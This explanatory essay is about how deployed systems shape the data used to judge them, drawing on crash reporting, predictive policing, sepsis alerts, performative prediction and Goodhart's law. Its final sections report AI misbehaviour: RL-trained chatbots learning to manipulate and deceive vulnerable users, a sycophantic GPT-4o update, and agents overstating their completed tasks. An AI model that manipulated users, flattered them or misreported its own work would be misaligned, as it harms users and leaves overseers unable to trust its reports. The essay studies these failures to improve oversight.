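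NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure, because companies do not have to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drove. The number of reports a company files depends on three things:

reported crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven × share of crashes the company learns about.

The public sees only the total number of reported crashes. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to call, because it learns of more of them. Raw counts could therefore be unfair to Tesla, whose cars transmit data.

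Reporting thresholds distort the counts further. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance, even though driver assistance is already in millions of vehicles. This is at least partly because companies have to report minor crashes only for automated driving systems.

In spring 2026, some commenters on the order asked NHTSA to require mileage. NHTSA declined because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and can request mileage when it investigates. It also rejected independent verification, which it said would delay the reports, and said misleading marketing was outside the scope of the proceeding. This reasoning is sound for finding defects, since a few crashes into parked fire engines can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But the order provides no way to test a claim that a system is seven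 times safer.

Three weeks later, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to do much of what it had just declined to do. Their letter, released by Markey's office (2026), calls for mandatory reporting of mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also object to Tesla's crash definitions, comparison fleet, five-second window and incomplete telemetry. These points come largely from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter does not independently confirm them.

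The senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July 2026 whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla responded to requests for comment, according to CNA's report on the letter, *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*. NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the public may then have another chance to argue for mileage reporting.

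### What redaction removes

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees the withheld information, but the public file shows a label in its place, according to the agency's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*.

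Some details of Tesla's crashes are public, although the senators write that Tesla redacts "all details." *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one of Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin hit a fixed object at 17 mph while going straight. But the public cannot learn what the car did in the seconds before the crash, or whether a later software version fixed the fault. According to Koopman, no other company redacts this much.

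Outsiders sometimes have to estimate the mileage themselves, as in Gioino's article, which counts 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, four times the rate in Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

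A better reason to doubt the comparison is that its definitions of a crash differ. Tesla's minor collisions include impacts that almost set off an airbag, whereas several of the Austin crashes happened at 1 to 4 mph. The mileage estimate is also based on paid miles and may leave out driving without passengers. The comparison therefore repeats Tesla's mistake of setting a broad count of crashes against a narrow one, this time to Tesla's disadvantage.

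### Waymo's figures

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas. Because nobody sits at the wheel, its crash rate is better evidence of how the automated system performs than a rate for supervised driving. Reuters describes Waymo's method as comparatively rigorous.

| | Tesla's comparison with the US average | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | A person supervising FSD | The automated system |
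| Human benchmark | All US vehicles | Human drivers in the same markets |
| Adjustment for location | Highway or other road | Types of road and neighbourhood |
| Crashes compared | Airbag crashes against towed-vehicle crashes | The same kind of crash on both sides |
| Publication | Company website, without peer review | Peer-reviewed journals, with outside researchers |

According to Gioino, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 127 million miles. Koopman cites 79% fewer airbag crashes, a rate about 4.8 times lower than Waymo's human benchmark. Tesla's highway figure of 5.9 is higher only because Tesla chose an easier benchmark.

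Even 127 million miles may yield few serious crashes, so percentages like these need a margin of error. In a hypothetical case where human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over that distance and the robotaxis had 3, the reduction is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 98%. Ten times the mileage at the same crash rates would narrow the interval to between 86% and 93%. Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so estimates for deaths are less certain at the same mileage.

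Waymo's researchers take part in the studies, and the mileage figures come from the company's own records. Peer reviewers can judge whether the benchmark suits the claim, but they don't normally inspect a company's vehicle logs. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash counts with the reports it files with NHTSA. California's new rules will add an official record of miles driven in the state, although Waymo will supply that number too.

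Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, as writing that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's results do not directly contradict him, because they concern injuries and airbag deployments, while he is asking about crashes of any kind. Robotaxis could injure far fewer people and still have as many minor crashes. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the benchmark for them is much weaker than the one for serious injuries.

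## How does a deployed system change the data it is judged on?

When a Tesla driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, they prevent the crash that would have exposed the mistake in the data. Many AI systems affect their own track records through a similar feedback loop. People act on a system's output, their actions influence which events are recorded, and the operator then uses those records to judge or retrain the system.

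### Patrols and recorded crime

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends her the money. Social Security's caller survey has a similar gap because it leaves out people served only by automation. The decisions under review also determine which cases have a known outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols, and the crimes those patrols find go into the next round of records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents phone in, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Only the discovered incidents depend on where the software sends officers.

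The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. It represents the crime records as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. She finds crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B. These are the true crime rates, so the model assumes that officers notice and record crime without bias.

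Let *x* be the share of balls that belong to A. On a given day, the chance of adding a ball for A is *x*λ_A, and the chance of adding one for B is (1 − *x*)λ_B. The expected share of new balls that belong to A is therefore

*x*λ_A / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B).

A fair record would instead give A the share λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra factors *x* and 1 − *x* are the department's own patrol shares, so the record measures crime weighted by how much the department patrols each area.

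If the two districts have the same crime rate, the formula reduces to *x*. New records then repeat the existing split, with no tendency towards 50:50. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run split is random, and that its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ, subtracting *x* from the formula shows how A's share tends to move:

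*x*(1 − *x*)(λ_A − λ_B) / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B).

This is negative whenever B has more crime, however small the difference, so A's share keeps shrinking. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. In the long run B gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

The drift towards one district can be very slow, however. On the model's average path, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's. If each district starts with one ball, B reaches 90% of the total only after A has about 9^10, or 3.5 billion, crimes on record. With crime rates this close, an imbalance in the old records matters more in practice than the drift. The drift is much faster in software that discards old records, because each new incident then makes up a larger share of the data.

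Ensign and colleagues simulated how police patrols would be divided between two districts of Oakland, California, using drug-crime data assembled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The district with the most police records had 609 incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in the other district, which was chosen at random. Estimates based on public-health data put drug use in the first district at only 1.6 times the level in the second. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the first district 61% of the time. When the simulation used only incidents that patrols discovered, it ended up sending all patrols there.

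Calls from residents reduce the drift because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reported incidents carry half the weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, A receives 46.4% of patrols in the long run under the paper's formula, close to the correct 47.6%. For Oakland's two busiest districts, the busier one receives about 60%, compared with the correct 57%. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they do not.

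Suppose a police department's software sends an officer to district A on 90 days out of 100 and to district B on the other 10, and she finds crime on 10% of her visits to each. She records nine crimes in A and one in B. The department could report that 90% of the crime its patrols found was in the district the software favoured, although crime is equally common in both. It can correct the data by discarding some of the incidents its patrols discovered. If it keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, it keeps on average 10% of the nine from A and 90% of the one from B, which is 0.9 of a crime from each.

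The chance of adding a ball becomes *x*(1 − *x*)λ_A for A and *x*(1 − *x*)λ_B for B. The patrol shares cancel in the ratio of these chances, which therefore equals the ratio of the true crime rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving more weight to people they were less likely to sample.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing product, retraining it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right rates. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right rates. A department can apply the correction without access to the software's inner workings, but it has to know how likely it was to send a patrol to each district. The correction cannot account for crime in a district that no patrol visits, or undo a bias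 in what officers choose to record.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Patrols in the urn model change what the police know about crime, not how much crime there is, but a prediction in a hospital can change the outcome itself. Suppose a warning system flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would develop a dangerous condition without intervention. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 60 cases. The records then show that 20 of the 100 alerts came true. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts followed by the predicted event, has fallen from 80% to 20% because the alerts worked. A poor system whose alerts everyone ignores could produce the same 20%.

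The best-documented hospital case concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100 several times an hour.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, which Wong and colleagues called "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

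A review article, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, reports that in the same test the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and generated alerts on 18% of all stays. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, 12% of the alerts were correct. At these rates, the model would flag about 180 of every 1,000 stays, only 22 of them correctly, and miss nearly 50 patients with sepsis.

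The model's low AUC is good evidence that it predicted poorly at that hospital. Wong and colleagues left out stays in which staff could have received live alerts, so it is unlikely that the model's warnings lowered its score by preventing sepsis.

Epic objected to the alert threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold could address the complaint about false alarms, but it would miss more patients with sepsis and would not improve the low AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

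In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. He attributes the disagreement to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Both parties could therefore have calculated correctly and still disagreed about how well the model worked, as with two vendors' resolution rates.

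### Predictions made after doctors already suspect sepsis

A sepsis warning is most useful before clinicians have noticed the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from predictions made before that point. They used data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

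| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. About 5% of the stays it flags involve sepsis, no better than if stays were picked at random. If a doctor orders a blood culture because she suspects sepsis, and the order raises the score, her judgement counts towards the model's measured accuracy. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that the team suspected some of the model's health data encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

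Earlier scores also draw on fewer test results, which may explain part of the decline. For a hospital deciding whether to buy a warning system, that is still a limitation of the product. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

The size of the decline depends on the model and the definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that excluding scores calculated after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics does not lower the AUC under two of three definitions of sepsis. Under one of those two, excluding scores calculated after the first lactate order lowers the AUC to 0.75.

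In reply to Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that several organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. This kind of evidence is reasonable to offer because a model that ranks patients poorly could still help if its alerts made staff check patients more often, an effect that an AUC does not measure.

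### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past data. In August 2025, the company said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one from 2021, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The team found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's figures. When they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, so the worst result from 2024 no longer describes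 the current product. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

The results also depend on whether the researcher evaluates the model per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. A per-patient analysis may use only the highest score from each stay, whereas a nurse has to interpret every score as it arrives.

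The four health systems were using the alerts during the test, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the new version's accuracy. Under their definition, a patient with organ dysfunction has sepsis only if clinicians also ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause may be counted as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. An alert can also make the model look worse by helping to prevent the sepsis it predicted.

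The researchers give two reasons to think the effect was small. First, the share of patients labelled with sepsis stayed close to its historical level. This makes a large rise in labels unlikely, but a similar share could include different patients. Second, the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version in the same workflow. This reason is stronger, although better-targeted alerts could still influence doctors more than the old ones did. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

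### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast of a bad outcome can also lead doctors to withhold care, which may then cause that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

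Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the centre used to treat everyone. Radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUC improves. The model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and withholding their treatment has widened the gap in survival between them and the other patients. A hospital board that saw only the AUC would think the deployment had gone well.

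Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the example, the model still predicts 40% for the second group, but only 20% survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because either doctors treat the same patients as before or the change in treatment had no effect. A useful model therefore has to lose its calibration, but a harmful model can lose it too.

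Retraining would remove this warning sign. If the centre fits the model to the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Those patients will still get no radiotherapy, and 20% will survive. The forecasts will then be accurate for both groups, even though the harm continues.

Whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse the possibilities in a simple setting.

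| Patients treated under the model | Treated before the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row, and a successful new sepsis alert belongs in the first. The table holds for a model that uses a single yes-or-no characteristic to change a policy of treating all patients the same way. It measures harm only by the outcome the model predicts, so it leaves out the side effects that patients avoid in the radiotherapy example. A real hospital already treats some patients and not others before it buys any software, so it can use the table to decide what to ask but can't apply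 it directly as a test.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined guidance from the US and European medicines regulators and found that the monitoring it describes centres on predictive performance. They argue that regulators should look at changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead. A simple before-and-after comparison may pick up other changes in care, so they favour trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model.

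### Performative prediction

Hospitals and banks often retrain their models, and people respond again to each new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical framework for this process. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

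In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model settings θ that minimise the average error on a fixed set of data. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the data depend on the model. D(θ) stands for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people have responded to a model with settings θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

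PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable in this sense, which shows that stability does not indicate whether people are better off.

To see how retraining reaches a stable point, suppose that an app publishes a forecast of how many people will visit a street market each week. People like a lively market, so a high forecast attracts visitors. In this invented example, the average number of visitors is 40 plus half the forecast. After each round, the developer sets the next forecast to that round's average.

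| Round | Forecast | Average number of visitors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 4 | 75 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| In the long run | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The stable forecast is 80, the solution to *f* = 40 + *f*/2. Once the forecast reaches 80, the app is right on average, but only 40 people would come without it. The forecast is accurate because it helped bring about the outcome. Someone who checks only its accuracy cannot distinguish this app from one that correctly predicts 80 visitors to a market where nobody reads the forecast.

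### When retraining settles down

The market forecasts converge because each change in the forecast moves the outcome by only half as much. If visitors rose by 1.2 for each additional person in the forecast, every round of retraining would push the number further up. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence:

ε < γ / β.

If the developer moves the model's settings by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The constant γ measures how sharply the average error rises as the settings move away from their best value, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. Under this condition, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the market example, γ and β are equal and ε is one half, so the distance to 80 halves each round.

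If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an invented example, a group of patients has an 80% risk of sepsis without early treatment and a 20% risk with it. The hospital gives early treatment to anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50%. At first the model predicts 80%, doctors treat the patients, and 20% develop sepsis. After retraining on these records, the model predicts 20%, early treatment stops, and 80% develop sepsis. The next version predicts 80% again. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example, in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

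The 50% threshold causes the cycle, because a tiny change in the score there makes a large difference to treatment. Many hospital protocols use such thresholds. To avoid the cycle, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment, rather than under whatever care the hospital gives.

### Accurate forecasts and predictable people

In the market example, 80 is both the stable forecast and the optimal one, as long as the forecast does not affect how much attendance varies from week to week. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

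Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chances depend on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, an event has a 60% chance of happening when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the chance it produces. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 70%, even though the event then happens only 65% of the time. The higher forecast overstates the event's chance, but it also pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict.

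The gain in this example is tiny, since the average squared error is 0.230 instead of 0.232. It still shows that a company can improve its reported error rate by making people more predictable, and that a method designed to minimise performative risk would do this without anyone intending it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the error function, stable models are close to optimal ones when the data respond only weakly to the model. When the response is strong, this guarantee is of little use. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model is good just because it no longer changes when the operator retrains it.

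### What an overseer would need to know

An overseer who joins in the final round of the market example sees a forecast of 80 and an average of 80 visitors. That fits a market where 40 people come anyway and the forecast draws additional visitors equal to half its value, but it also fits one where 80 come whatever the app predicts. She cannot distinguish the two markets if the forecast stays the same, no matter how many weeks she observes. Data from two of the earlier rounds would be enough to distinguish them. When the forecast rose from 40 to 60, attendance rose from 60 to 70, so attendance rises by half of any increase in the forecast.

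Operators need to keep the predictions of old versions and the outcomes that followed, instead of overwriting them at each update. An overseer of a hospital model would also need to know which clinicians saw each prediction, when they saw it and what treatment they gave. An overseer of a policing model would need to know how likely each district was to be patrolled. Most of this information is routinely available at the time but impossible to reconstruct later.

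Even a full log may not be enough to tell whether the prediction brought the extra ten visitors. If the market got a new car park between the first and second rounds, those visitors might have come because of that. Randomly varying who receives a prediction would separate the effect of the prediction from that of the car park.

The mathematical models also simplify how people respond to a deployed system. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the operator deploys it, but clinicians who have seen many false alarms may ignore a later version that deserves attention. In the urn model, patrols do not deter crime, although real ones might. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data, but their simulated borrowers changed their applications according to an assumed formula, and the changes did not affect whether they defaulted.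 The mathematics can show that a feedback loop is possible and where it leads, but measuring its strength in a particular hospital or bank requires observation.

Recent research tries to measure the strength of this effect while a system is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes hold-out sets, in which the operator keeps part of the population outside the model's influence and uses their outcomes to evaluate and retrain the model. This is hard to arrange when the model predicts a patient's risk of dying. The review also covers a healthcare framework that works with data the model has already affected and tracks performance under specified conditions rather than overall.

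Other methods look for the cause of a change in the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect whether a shift in a data stream comes from the model's own predictions or from something outside it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that uses interventions to check whether predictions affect outcomes. The basic version runs once, and an appendix adapts it for continuous monitoring. An outside overseer usually cannot run such a test alone, because only the operator can change the predictions that people receive.

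## What happens when a system is trained on its metric or writes its own record?

An operator that chooses between chatbots by their resolution rates can pick the one that solves fewer problems. For example, a hypothetical retailer tries two support bots on 1,000 cases each, using software that counts a case as resolved when the customer goes silent.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 500 | 450 |
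| Handed to an employee | 400 | 150 |
| Lost in silence | 100 | 400 |
| Reported resolution rate | 60% | 85% |
| True resolution rate | 50% | 45% |
| Customers helped, if employees solve 90% of the cases they get | 860 | 585 |

The retailer picks bot B because its reported rate is 25 points higher. Each reported rate is the true rate plus the share of customers who gave up. B's true rate is 5 points lower than the other bot's, but its share of customers who gave up is 30 points higher.

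Training can repeat the retailer's mistake thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is the resolution rate, training will reinforce any habit that makes customers stop replying, including habits too slight for a product manager to notice.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

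In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four forms, which often occur together but need different remedies.

The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose the retailer tests many versions of a bot. Their true resolution rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the small test samples add random error with the same spread. If both follow a normal distribution, a version that scores 66% has an expected true rate of

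60 + (3² / (3² + 3²)) × (66 − 60) = 63%.

On average, half of the highest-scoring version's lead is luck, though that version is still the best bet. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this form of it seems the easiest to beat, because an operator who knows the size of the error can discount high scores in advance.

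In the extremal form, selection pushes the metric into a range where nobody has checked it. The retailer may have telephoned its silent customers when its bot still readily passed difficult cases to employees, and found most of them satisfied. Once the bot almost never passes cases on, many more of the silent customers will be dissatisfied. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings understate the damage to expect. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp and come without warning.

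The causal form arises when the person using the metric changes the system it describes. A planner with an accurate model of wind speeds can build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Similarly, a chatbot update that mentions the telephone line less often makes silence a poorer sign of satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example is a teacher who changes the grades, which does not change what the pupils have learned.

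The adversarial form requires a second party with its own goals, such as a vendor paid for each resolution. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. They also classify Campbell's law as adversarial.

Bot B scores better mainly because more of its customers give up, which improves the metric but is unrelated to the goal. This difference is systematic, so if the retailer repeated the trial with 100,000 cases, B would win again and the retailer would only become more confident in its mistake.

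The damage such selection can do depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). If large gaps are common enough, a search for the highest score mostly finds candidates with huge errors. An overseer should therefore ask how wrong the figure could be at worst (Bot B's rate was 40 points too high) as well as on average.

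### Checking whether a system gains by moving its score

A causal influence diagram is a drawing that helps to find such problems before a system goes into use. It has one kind of box for the system's decisions, another for the events they may affect, and a third for the score the system is trained to raise. Arrows show what influences what. The system can gain by influencing an event only if arrows lead from its decision to that event and from there to the score. For the retailer's bot, there are two such routes:

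- reply → problem solved → customer leaves → score
- reply → customer gives up → customer leaves → score

The second route lets the bot raise its score without solving anything. If the retailer scored the bot by whether the money reached the customer's account, giving up would no longer raise the score. The retailer would then have to redraw the diagram, because a bot that can issue refunds could raise the new score by paying people who were owed nothing.

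A diagram can show that a route exists, but not whether a system will find it during training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) separates these questions. In its terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learning system if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and the system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the incoming data that the system itself causes, as in performative prediction.

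Changing who the users are can cause such a shift. Suppose an app has 800 easy-going users, who approve of 80% of its answers, and 200 demanding ones, who approve of 30%. If everyone rates equally often, the approval rate is 70%. If half of the demanding users leave in frustration, the rate rises to 74%, although the app has not improved for anyone. This creates an incentive to drive demanding users away.

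Krueger and colleagues point out that a myopic algorithm, one that considers only the immediate reward, can hide an incentive like this from the system. An app trained only on the rating of the current answer gains nothing when a user fails to return next month. But an operator who tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest approval rate after three months may select a version that drives people away, even though each version was trained myopically.

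Failure to observe the behaviour proves little, since the system may have lacked the capacity or training to learn it, or may have missed it by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore build very simple test environments, called "unit tests", where they can be confident that a system will pursue any incentive its training reveals. A developer can use such a test to check whether a training method reveals the incentive, but an overseer cannot learn from it how strongly a commercial app acts on that incentive.

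### Models trained on users' approval

Thumbs-up buttons give developers a reward signal that is easy to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to get that feedback through manipulation and deception.

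Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This targeting barely changes the overall approval rate. If 70% of users approve at first and the models win over every vulnerable user, the rate rises by only 0.6 points. Reading transcripts helps only if the sample is large enough. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of containing no vulnerable user, and it takes 149 users to bring that chance below 5%.

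Williams and Carroll describe two remedies that may seem promising: further safety training and a second model that filters out problematic answers during training. The filter would have to recognise manipulation from the text, which is hard when the same sentence is harmless to one user and harmful to another. The experiments used simulated users, so the results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

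OpenAI has described a milder failure in a product with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

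OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the metrics looked good before the launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, showed no cause for concern. The small group of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

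The A/B tests were a weak check because they used some of the same evidence as the training. The results OpenAI looks at in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get approval was likely to do well. A rating given seconds after an answer cannot reflect whether the advice worked out. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

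OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch based on human judgement even if the A/B tests look good. In its account, OpenAI is unusually candid about the decision but doesn't report how sycophantic the model measured before and after the update, or how much each change contributed.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

In the cases so far, the model at least did not control the record of what happened. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, usually finishes by writing a message about what it has done. If the operator counts tasks as complete based on these messages, the agent writes its own performance record.

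Suppose an agent takes on 200 programming jobs and reports completing 180. An engineer runs the programs and finds that 150 work. The operator's dashboard shows a completion rate of 90%, while the true rate is 75%. The other 30 claims of success are false. They make up 17% of the agent's claims and affect 15% of all jobs.

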